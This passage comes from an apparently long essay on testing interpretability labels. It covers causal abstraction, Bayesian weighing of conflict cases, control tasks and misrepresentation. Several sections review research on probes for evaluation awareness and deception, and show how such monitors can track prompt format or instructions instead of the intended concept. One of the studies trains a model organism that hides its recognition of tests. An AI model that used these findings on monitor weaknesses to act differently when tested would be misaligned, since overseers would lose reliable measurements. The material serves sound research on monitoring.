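Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion". The part of the activation along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $x$ to the output, the part along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $-x$, and the third unit contributes $x$, so the network computes $x - x + x$. On this view, the supposedly illusory first direction does carry the input, but the second normally cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but doubt that real networks contain as many perfectly cancelling pairs as this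 view would need to explain their findings.

Their evidence from a real model is less convincing than the example. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, can usually supply "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody. Makelov and colleagues searched its feed-forward layers for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Wu and colleagues point out that swapping along the directions Makelov and colleagues found produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a swap narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. Swaps that almost never change the answer are weak examples of deceptively successful swaps. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine, because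 it fits what earlier work had established about how GPT-2 does the task.

The dispute matters less when choosing a label in the copying network than in other networks, because the copying network's disconnected unit holds the same quantity as its working unit. In general, the disconnected part can hold any property that distinguishes the two inputs, which is how the unused gender neuron in *Parasite Features* came to control the choice of verb. A successful swap is better evidence for a label if the inputs differ in the named concept but not in competing concepts, and if the connected part of the direction also varies with the named concept on ordinary text.

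### How many algorithms fit one network?

Researchers sometimes test a whole algorithm instead of a single label. They write down the steps they think the network follows and match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and the network and count how often the outputs agree. If the outputs always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

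More than one algorithm can pass these tests on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found several algorithms that fitted the same network, and single algorithms that each fitted more than one part of it.

A network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, and it should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The units compute

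$$h_1 = \max(0,\; a + b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

and the output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, where anything above 0.5 counts as 1. One possible algorithm counts the ones and answers 1 if the count is 1. Another works out whether the inputs differ and reports the result. Match either algorithm's variable to the two hidden units together. Swapping in both units from another input always gives the other input's answer, as both algorithms predict. The labels "number of ones" and "the inputs differ" therefore both score 100%.

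A third algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first is true. It also fits, with $h_1$ as "at least one" and $h_2$ as "both", and it predicts correctly even when a researcher swaps just one of the units.

All three fit because a swap reveals only differences that affect the output. The label "number of ones" distinguishes the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), while "the inputs differ" does not, but the right answer is 0 for both. Reading the units helps because their values are (0, 0) when the input has no ones and (2, 1) when it has two, and "the inputs differ" would not explain that difference. Swapping smaller parts also helps because only the third algorithm predicts what happens when $h_1$ changes alone. Researchers can therefore rule out more algorithms by requiring an algorithm to pass several kinds of test, as Méloux and colleagues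 mention, and by deciding beforehand which parts of the network it must account for. These tests still cannot distinguish two algorithms that make the same predictions on all of them.

The problem becomes much worse if researchers can use any map they like to match variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any neural network. If every city produces a different activation, the map can act as a lookup table, identifying the city from its activation and assigning whatever value the algorithm requires, such as the number of letters in the name of the city's country. To carry out a swap, the map looks up an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network and the algorithm then agree perfectly, but the map has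 done the algorithm's computation, so researchers learn nothing from the result about how the network is organised.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch activations but can't store an arbitrary table. Testing on new inputs also helps, because a table built for one set of cities has no entries for others. RAVEL does both for most of its methods. But Sutter and colleagues warn that the linear restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and that without it researchers have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. In Othello, "mine" works better than "black" as the label for a disc when the map is linear, but either label works when the map can multiply two quantities.

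## How much evidence does one dissociation give?

A conflict case lowers confidence in a label by an amount that depends on how much better the rival predicts the result. The calculation is easiest with odds. If a researcher thinks a label is four times as likely to be right as its rival, the odds are 4 to 1. After a new result, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{label})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{rival})}.$$

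Suppose a variable matches the concept it encodes 90% of the time, and in one case where the label and a rival concept conflict, it matches the rival. This result has probability 0.1 if the label is right and 0.9 if the rival is, so the odds in favor of the label fall by a factor of 9. Odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 9, and the probability that the label is right falls from 80% to 31%.

That factor assumes that the researcher classified the case correctly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the researcher misjudged the concept, so that the concept really agrees with the rival in this case. A text marked "not about coffee", for instance, might be about coffee after all. If the label is right, the probability that the variable goes with the rival is now

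$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26,$$

and the odds fall by a factor of only $0.9/0.26 \approx 3.5$. The label's probability is then 54%, so it is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The possibility that something was misjudged matters less when the result favours the label, because a misjudgement could explain why a correct label failed the test but hardly helps to explain why a wrong one passed. A result in the label's favour has a probability of 0.74 if the label is right and 0.1 if the rival is, so it multiplies the odds on the label by 7.4 instead of 9.

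Some apparent dissociations barely change the odds that a label is correct. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. In each of six models, they found a direction that separated test prompts from ordinary user requests with an AUROC above 0.7. But the direction's scores correlated only weakly with whether a model's reply mentioned being tested. The strongest correlation was below 0.19, and in four of the models the best random direction correlated more strongly. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness. We would therefore expect a weak correlation whether the direction encodes evaluation awareness or benchmark style, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1.

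### Twenty cases from one template

A researcher can make twenty conflict cases in a minute by writing one template sentence and changing a name or a number in it. If each case had an independent 20% chance of a misjudged concept, twenty results favoring the rival would divide the odds by $3.46^{20}$, or about 60 billion.

But a mistake in the template affects all twenty cases at once. If there is a 20% chance that the template itself misjudges the concept, the odds fall by a factor of

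$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{0.8 \times 0.1^{20} + 0.2 \times 0.9^{20}} \approx \frac{1}{0.2} = 5.$$

Another thousand cases from the same template would leave this factor at 5. Two cases, each from a separately designed template, would divide the odds by $3.46^2 \approx 12$, so they are better evidence than the twenty from one template. Gemini's counterexamples to reasoning features have a similar weakness, because it wrote all the texts for a feature from one description.

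An accidental cue can link cases in the same way. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, without otherwise saying so. They used the symbol's presence or absence to label every prompt, and checked whether probes built on the original model could predict the label from activations recorded before the symbol appeared.

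One direction, computed from prompts that announce either a test or normal use, had an AUROC of 0.931 (95% confidence interval 0.920 to 0.942) on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. On the other three sets of prompts, its AUROC was between 0.443 and 0.494, slightly worse than guessing. This is probably because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The BBH prompts were therefore roughly equivalent to a single comparison between two openings. The narrow interval shows how much the score would vary with more prompts of the same two kinds, but does not show how well the direction would do on a third kind. Across all four sets, the best of the ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661.

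### What survival excludes

A failed test and a passed test differ in how much we can conclude from them. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the variable encodes the concept named by the label, a 25% chance that it encodes a known rival, and a 25% chance that it encodes a third property nobody has thought of. Suppose also that the third property agrees with the label in the conflict case.

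| Explanation | Before | If the variable goes with the label | If it goes with the known rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| The known rival | 25% | 4% | 75% |
| The third property | 25% | 32% | 8% |

More cases of this kind could eliminate the known rival, but they could never raise the label's probability above 67%, because they don't affect its odds against the third property. A failed test counts against the label even if the researcher has overlooked other explanations, whereas a successful test excludes only the rivals that predicted a different result.

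An experiment on evaluation awareness contains both outcomes. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) suspected that the usual probes detect the layout of benchmark questions, such as a list of options from A to D. The usual training data can't separate layout from evaluation, because it consists of benchmark questions and casual requests from real users. Devbunova added two kinds of conflict case: user requests that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions, and casually worded evaluation prompts taken from the opening lines of dialogues in a conversation benchmark. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

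| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User requests | User requests in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe followed layout in both conflict cells. Rewriting the user requests in academic prose, without a benchmark layout, had almost no effect on it, so it did not respond to formality.

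This is strong evidence that the probe doesn't track where a prompt came from. It is weaker evidence about evaluation awareness, which concerns what the model takes a prompt to be. A user's request rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test, while the opening line of an everyday conversation does not. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave open models Devbunova's prompts and asked them to judge the context. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, recognised over 90% of the benchmark questions as evaluations but got almost none of the rewritten requests right. The first probe therefore agreed with the model's own answers. If there is a 50% chance that the rewriting changed what the model should think, all the rewritten requests together can at most halve the odds that the probe tracks evaluation awareness.

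The second probe passed, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the concept of evaluation independently of format. But the probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same sources. All the deployment prompts, and none of the evaluation prompts, came originally from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. A probe that detected ShareGPT's subject matter would produce the same results in the second row. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would need user requests from another collection and test prompts written in the style of ShareGPT.

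### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Each study so far used one or a few sets of prompts to find a direction. The choice of prompts can affect the result more than the model being measured does.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues introduced a common method in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", recorded activations at the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other. They tested the resulting direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half the prompts were labelled as testing and half as deployment, and the direction separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.816.

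Other researchers then used such scores to compare models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and disagreed. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest, and in Qwen 2.5 it rose and fell without a clear trend.

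Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how much these scores depend on wording. Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation, such as a benchmark, a certification or a trial watched by human supervisors, and six of normal use, such as a private chat or a request from an app. All twelve descriptions framed the same tasks. For each of the 36 pairs of evaluation and normal-use descriptions, Noël computed a direction by subtracting the average activation under the normal-use description from the average under the evaluation description. Noël then scored each direction on the same 400 prompts by the distance between its AUROC and 0.5, using whichever layer made that distance largest.

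The next table shows scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Every row uses the supervised trial as the evaluation framing, so only the deployment framing changes.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in the middle of a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
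| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first row would report that evaluation awareness increases with size, and one who chose the last would report that it decreases. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

A correlation across only four points can easily be strong by chance. Noël therefore split the 400 prompts into halves and computed each framing pair's trend in each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller samples, so the trends come largely from the framings. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations, but in less even proportions. In OLMo-2, 83% of the framing pairs gave a positive correlation, so a researcher who used only one pair would usually have found a positive correlation.

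The directions themselves also differed between framing pairs. Two directions that Noël computed from the same framings, using different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framing pairs, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the deployment framing. The 0.37 average includes comparisons between directions that share one of their two framings. If the three parts add up, directions with no framing in common should have a cosine of about 0.27.

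### Why more test items don't help

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests. Suppose several examiners mark every student's essay. Some of the variation in marks comes from differences between students, and some from examiners who are strict with everybody. A third part, called the interaction, comes from examiners disagreeing about which students are better. An examiner's strictness has little effect on the ranking if everybody has the same examiner, but the interaction changes it.

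In Noël's study, framing pairs play the role that examiners play in scoring students, with the models in place of the students. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.15 under one pair, and the scores are reversed under another. Both models average 0.175, and all the differences in score come from the interaction between model and framing pair. Adding test items would measure the scores more precisely, but the two rankings would still contradict each other.

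For $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of test items, the reliability of a ranking is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{a}{k} + \dfrac{b}{n} + \dfrac{c}{kn}}.$$

Here $a$ is the interaction between models and framings, $b$ is the interaction between models and items, and $c$ is the remaining variance, each divided by the variance between models. A value of 1 means another choice of framings and items would give the same ranking. Researchers often aim for 0.80.

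Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one framing pair and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018. Noël's results imply that $a$ is about 46 and $b$ about 3.4, so with one framing pair, even unlimited items would raise the reliability only to $1/(1+46) \approx 0.02$. With unlimited framings and the study's four blocks of items, it would rise to $1/(1+3.4/4) \approx 0.54$.

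Noël estimates that a comparison would need about nine framing pairs to reach 0.80, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. An analysis that accounts for the crossing puts the number of evaluation framings at 56. Crossing matters because the 36 pairs contain only twelve descriptions, so they are not 36 independent samples, just as twenty sentences from one template are not twenty. Treating the pairs as independent raised the estimated reliability of the whole design from 0.257 to 0.629. Noël connects this with a mistake that the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973, in which researchers commonly generalised from the few words they had tested to a whole language.

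Choices that papers seldom report also had a large effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. When Noël added the choice of version to the design, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance. Changing the invisible line-ending characters in the text once reversed the sign of a main result.

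### What happens to the published results

Noël attributes the disagreement between Chaudhary's group and Manek to framing, because both of their correlations lie within the range that the 36 pairs produced. That range shows that framing could cause such a disagreement, but it probably didn't cause this one, since both studies report taking their contrasting prompts, a set of 203, from Nguyen and colleagues. Differences in their models and in some details of the analysis seem more likely explanations. Noël also notes that the two studies tested different generations of Gemma and Llama, so their trends were never directly comparable.

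The scaling result changed little under the one correction Noël could apply. Choosing the best of many layers raises any model's score, and subtracting an estimate of this advantage lowered the correlation with size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Manek's other main finding, that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones, was less robust. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer of a typical model moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. The shift may be real, but the best layer varies too much to establish it.

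Chaudhary and colleagues had excluded Qwen models because of anomalous results, which they linked to reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. Noël tested this explanation much like a label. Exposure to the benchmark is a fact about the model, so it should raise the scores of small Qwen models under any framing. But the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 pairs, so the anomaly can't by itself show that the models had seen the data.

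The figure of 0.8% comes from only four models, and it rose to 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. Noël also says that the study judges an estimator, the procedure that turns prompts and activations into a score. The result doesn't show whether models represent being tested, because a model could have a stable variable for evaluation that differences between pairs of prompts measure badly.

### Word counts and control tasks

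Before concluding that a direction encodes a concept, researchers can run the same test on something that plainly lacks the concept. One option is a surface-feature baseline, a classifier that uses only the text, such as its length or words, and not the network's activations. Nguyen and colleagues included two such baselines. Prompt length had an AUROC of 0.584 and the number of special characters had 0.598, both well below their probe's 0.816. They concluded that the probe was not merely exploiting spurious correlations.

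Noël tried a stronger baseline on the same 400 prompts, a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. It had an AUROC of 0.993. The test prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were requests from real users, so words such as "choice" and "write" distinguished the two. The benchmark therefore contains hardly any conflict cases between "evaluation" and "has the vocabulary of a multiple-choice question", and a high score on it isn't evidence for one label over the other. The comparison doesn't show that word counts work better than activations, because the classifier was trained on the labels of these prompts and Nguyen's probe was not.

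A bag-of-words classifier detects some concepts better than others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier using single words and pairs of words detected toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. The same kind of classifier reached 0.83 for positive and negative opinions, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations. Word counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly, so the activations must contain more information about opinion than the word counts do.

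*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports the margin over such baselines as its main result. Kazei asked small models factual questions and trained probes to predict, before the first word of the reply, whether the model would refuse or confidently give a wrong answer. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines, which used the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. The probe outperformed the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. Probes for whether Qwen's answer would be correct outperformed the baselines by 3.0 points at most, which is within the variation between test samples. Kazei adds that even a useless probe would have a small advantage, because its score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline score is the best from only four attempts.

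The probe may also have merely memorised which words go with which answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to detect this. A control task assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so if "dog" gets label 7, the probe must answer 7 for every "dog". The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

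They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predicted parts of speech equally well, but the second could memorise almost any set of labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may therefore have come from individual words being easier to recognise there.

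Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can supply the random answers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its tests found 74.48% accuracy on random labels for a probing method that other tests had suggested was the most selective. A representation that identifies each word already contains most of the information needed for the control task.

High selectivity also doesn't rule out rival explanations that correlate with the named concept. In the earlier example of a "harmful request" direction that followed question form, random labels would have shown that the probe wasn't memorising, but not that it was detecting questions. A control task can test a rival only if the researcher builds the rival into it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation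 from a model's written-out reasoning will restore the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position, which kept position as informative as before but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

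Noël adapted the idea to directions that involve no training. For each of the published question pairs, Noël randomly kept or reversed the difference between the "yes" and "no" activations before averaging, so the resulting direction was unrelated to evaluation. Such directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. The scoring method raises their scores because it takes the best of many layers and counts an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to one of 0.7. The published score of 0.190 for the 7B model was below the average for these directions, which was 0.203 or 0.220 depending on the prompt format.

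### Wrong, too broad or mixed

When a label fails a dissociation test, the variable may encode a mixture of the labelled concept and the rival, rather than the rival alone. Suppose a researcher gives the label a probability of 60%, the rival 10%, and a mixture of the two 30%, and that a mixture would match the rival in half of the conflict cases. After one case in which the variable matches the rival, the probabilities are 20% for the label, 30% for the rival and 50% for the mixture, so the mixture is still more likely than the rival.

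The three diagnoses need different tests. Conflict cases can expose a wrong label, and edits that change only the rival can expose a mixture, as they did for the restaurant-service probes. A label is too broad if the variable tracks only part of the concept. For example, a feature named "hot drinks" might respond to coffee in every language but never to tea. This can happen even if the variable doesn't track a rival, so the researcher has to test different kinds of hot drink.

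Researchers can sometimes replace a wrong label with a useful one. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that certain deception probes respond when a prompt tells the model to deceive, whether or not the model then deceives anyone. "Has instructions to deceive" is a better label, and a monitor for such instructions could still be valuable, though a developer could not use it to tell whether a particular reply was false.

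Deception may also be too broad a category for one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of prompts for building the probe accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. The best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results. However, tests on artificial data suggested that similar gains are possible when the type is known beforehand.

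Nayan and colleagues make the same complaint about evaluation awareness, concluding that the name covers at least three separate things. They compared six measures that go by that name across up to 37 models, and only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests in transcripts changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was presented in a different way (a correlation of −0.79).

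Unreliable measurement could produce much the same pattern. If two measures have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, their observed correlation will on average be the true correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. Noël estimates a reliability of 0.018 for a single framing pair in Qwen2.5, so a probe score would correlate at only about 0.13 even with a perfect measure of the same thing. For OLMo-2, where the reliability was 0.263, the limit would be about 0.51. Researchers would need to measure each kind of evaluation awareness reliably before they could tell whether the kinds are separate.

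Noël's directions are mixtures, since most of their variance belongs to particular framings. If the framing-specific parts are unrelated to one another, averaging all 36 directions would divide each of those parts by six and raise the common share from 27% to about 70%. A researcher would still have to identify the concept that the common part represents. In the one evaluation framing that Noël quotes in full, supervisors watch the conversation, and in all three deployment framings quoted with it, nobody is grading the model. If the other framings are similar, "being watched" would fit the common part as well as "being tested". To separate the two, a researcher could describe a real customer-service chat that a manager is monitoring, and an automated test whose results nobody will read.

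## Could the variable encode the concept and simply be mistaken?

Every dissociation test assumes that the network made no error in the conflict case, and a defender of the label can reject that assumption. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) point out in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk still has the concept of a cat. Likewise, the coffee feature might be correctly labeled but misrepresent its input when it responds to "coffin". If defenders could always give this reply, no conflict case could count against any label, so researchers need a way to tell an error from a wrong label.

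### Horse, or cow on a dark night

Philosophers met this difficulty when they tried to explain in physical terms how a brain state can be about something. Fred Dretske and others began with the idea that a brain state might represent horses because it carries information about them, as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that a horse is present only if the probability of a horse, given that state and some background conditions, is 1.

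Suppose a person sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. The person's "horse" state is active without a horse, so it can't carry the information that a horse is there. At most, it carries the information that there is a horse or a cow on a dark night. That is true, so under the definition, the mistake counts as a correct representation. This is called the disjunction problem because a disjunction is an "or" statement in logic.

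Weaker measures of information don't settle whether a variable is mistaken. Suppose a collection of 1,000 pictures includes 95 of horses and 5 of cows in the dark, and a variable is active on exactly those 100. The label "horse" matches the variable's activity on 995 pictures, while "horse or cow in the dark" matches it on all 1,000. A researcher can always improve the fit by adding the cause of each apparent error to the label, so fit alone can never show that a variable is wrong.

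Wentworth and Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, apply the problem to neural networks. They imagine an image-denoising network that turns a dim picture of a cow into a picture of a horse. A researcher who found the network's horse vector would see it respond to horses and to some cows, and might conclude that the vector mixes several concepts when the network had only mistaken those cows for horses.

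An unexpected activation may also fit the variable's label without being an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make a person think of dogs when no dog is present, though the person believes nothing false. Similarly, a coffee feature might be active on "What do people drink at breakfast?" because coffee is a likely answer.

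### What makes an activation an error?

Jerry Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence, which he first published in 1987 and refined in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule can make somebody think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped triggering the thought, painted mules would stop too. If the person learned to spot the paint, zebras would still trigger the thought. Because the mule's effect depends on the zebras' effect and not the reverse, the thought is about zebras, and the mule causes an error.

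But both animals trigger the thought through their stripes. If a striped appearance stopped triggering it, zebras would stop triggering it too, so by the same reasoning, the thought seems to be about a striped appearance, which the mule really has. This kind of result would be welcome for the layer-29 coffee feature, because "coffee" and "coffin" both activate it through the letters "coff", and neither response depends on the other. For concepts in general, though, the theory risks implying that every concept is about an object's appearance rather than the object itself.

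Another answer relies on function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to do so, because pumping blood explains why natural selection preserved hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because it doesn't explain why they were preserved. Similarly, a state whose function is to detect horses malfunctions when a cow activates it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a network's states functions too, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, while evolution relies on random mutation, but they see no reason for that difference to matter here.

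The functional account explains how a state can be wrong most of the time. Suppose an animal loses 100 units of fitness by ignoring a predator and 1 unit by fleeing when there is no predator. It does best to flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101. If the chance is 5% each time it flees, 19 of every 20 alarms will be false, yet the alarm state still has the function of detecting predators.

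But past selection may not favour one label over another. A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's post imagines that nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Responding to dark cows would then never have been a disadvantage, so the history of selection would fit "horse" and "horse or cow on a dark night" equally well. The same applies to a network whose training pictures included no dark cows. Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of a learning period, so errors can occur only afterwards. But a dark cow would also have activated the state if one had appeared during that period.

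Training also acts on the whole network. Another comment notes that a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to a strange mixture, such as horses, dark cows and submarines, as long as it had enough components in the right arrangement. No single component would then need the function of detecting horses.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a third answer, that a state's content is whatever helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. If a person uses a state to find animals to ride, its correlation with horses explains the successes, and the dark cow explains a failure. The content therefore depends on the task. If the person needed an animal to pull a cart, the cow would do just as well, and "horse or cow" would explain the successes better.

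### A test for error

None of these theories gives a researcher a simple procedure, but a comment on Wentworth and Petersen's post suggests one, which is to check what the observer expects to see when they point a flashlight at the animal. An observer who confidently expects a horse has made a mistake, but one who thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely may have a state that means "horse or cow at night".

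If a network makes an error about a concept, the error should affect everything the network does with that concept. Suppose a model that answers questions about pictures is given a picture of a cow at dusk, and its "horse" variable is high.

| | The variable means "horse" and is wrong | The variable means "horse or cow in the dark" and is right |
|---|---|---|
| What sound does the animal make? | A neigh | A neigh or a moo |
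| What is its young called? | A foal | A foal or a calf |
| Does it have a divided hoof? | No | Perhaps |
| Effect of lowering the variable | The answers get better | The answers get worse |

In the last row, lowering the variable should make "moo" and "calf" more likely if it encodes "horse" and is mistaken, because this removes false information. If the variable instead means "horse or cow in the dark", lowering it removes true information, so those answers should become less likely.

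If the model instead answers "moo" and "calf" from the start, it has recognised the cow, and the variable probably encodes something that horses and cows share, such as the outline of a large four-legged animal. Such a variable would produce only some horse-related behaviour, such as describing the animal as large.

The questions alone can give an unclear result. If 95% of the animals that activate the variable are horses, a model that uses it as a sign of "horse or cow in the dark" should still assign a 95% probability to a neigh, which looks much like a confident mistake. The last row helps distinguish the two labels because they predict changes in opposite directions.

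Correct answers don't fully rule out an error either. Another comment on the post notes that later parts of the network may correct a detector's mistakes. The model's horse variable might be mistaken, but the model could still answer "moo" because it detected the horns. In that case, hiding the horns should make it answer "neigh". The same comment adds that the measurement may be at fault. If a sparse autoencoder's "cat" feature responds to raccoons, the model may confuse the two animals, or the autoencoder's training may have produced a feature that doesn't match the model's own cat detector.

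Wrong answers show that the network has misclassified the cow as a horse, but not which variable is responsible. An outline variable might respond correctly and activate a separate horse variable in a later layer. Lowering the activation of either variable could then improve the answers. A written sentence about a horse would help distinguish the two, because it should activate the horse variable without any outline.

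The coffee feature in layer 29 fails this test. If the model had mistaken the coffin for coffee, it should have gone on to write about cups or milk, but it wrote about a funeral. Error is a better supported explanation for Devbunova's first probe, because the model also misjudged nearly all the user requests in benchmark layout. But the model's answers are only one kind of behaviour, and both they and the probe might have followed the layout. It would help to know whether the model also changes its behaviour on these requests in the ways it does during real tests.

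### Harding's three criteria

The intervention in the last row of the table resembles one that Harding (2023) defines in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property, and a test for each.

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. Researchers test this with a probe.
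2. **Use.** The network uses that information for its task. Researchers test this by making probes for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. The output should then get worse in the way the label predicts.
3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation can have the wrong value for the property. Researchers test for an actual error by moving the probes' predictions towards the correct value, again leaving other properties alone. The output should then improve in the way the label predicts.

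Removing the information should change the output in the way the label predicts, not just make it worse. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. Removing information about number should bring the two probabilities closer together. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output has got worse, but the researcher has disturbed tense, not number.

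Harding's example of an error concerns the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room." Suppose BERT wrongly judges it ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The distance between the correct labels $p$ and a probe's prediction $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_z p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

Since the correct label is certainly "noun", the distance reduces to $-\log q(\text{noun})$. If the probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.2, the distance is 1.61. An intervention that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the distance to 0.11. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activation probably misrepresented the word. If that probability stays the same, the explanation was wrong or the intervention missed the information BERT uses.

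An improvement on this one sentence could also occur if the intervention made BERT more likely to accept any sentence. A useful control is "She waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. The same push towards "noun" should make BERT less likely to accept that sentence.

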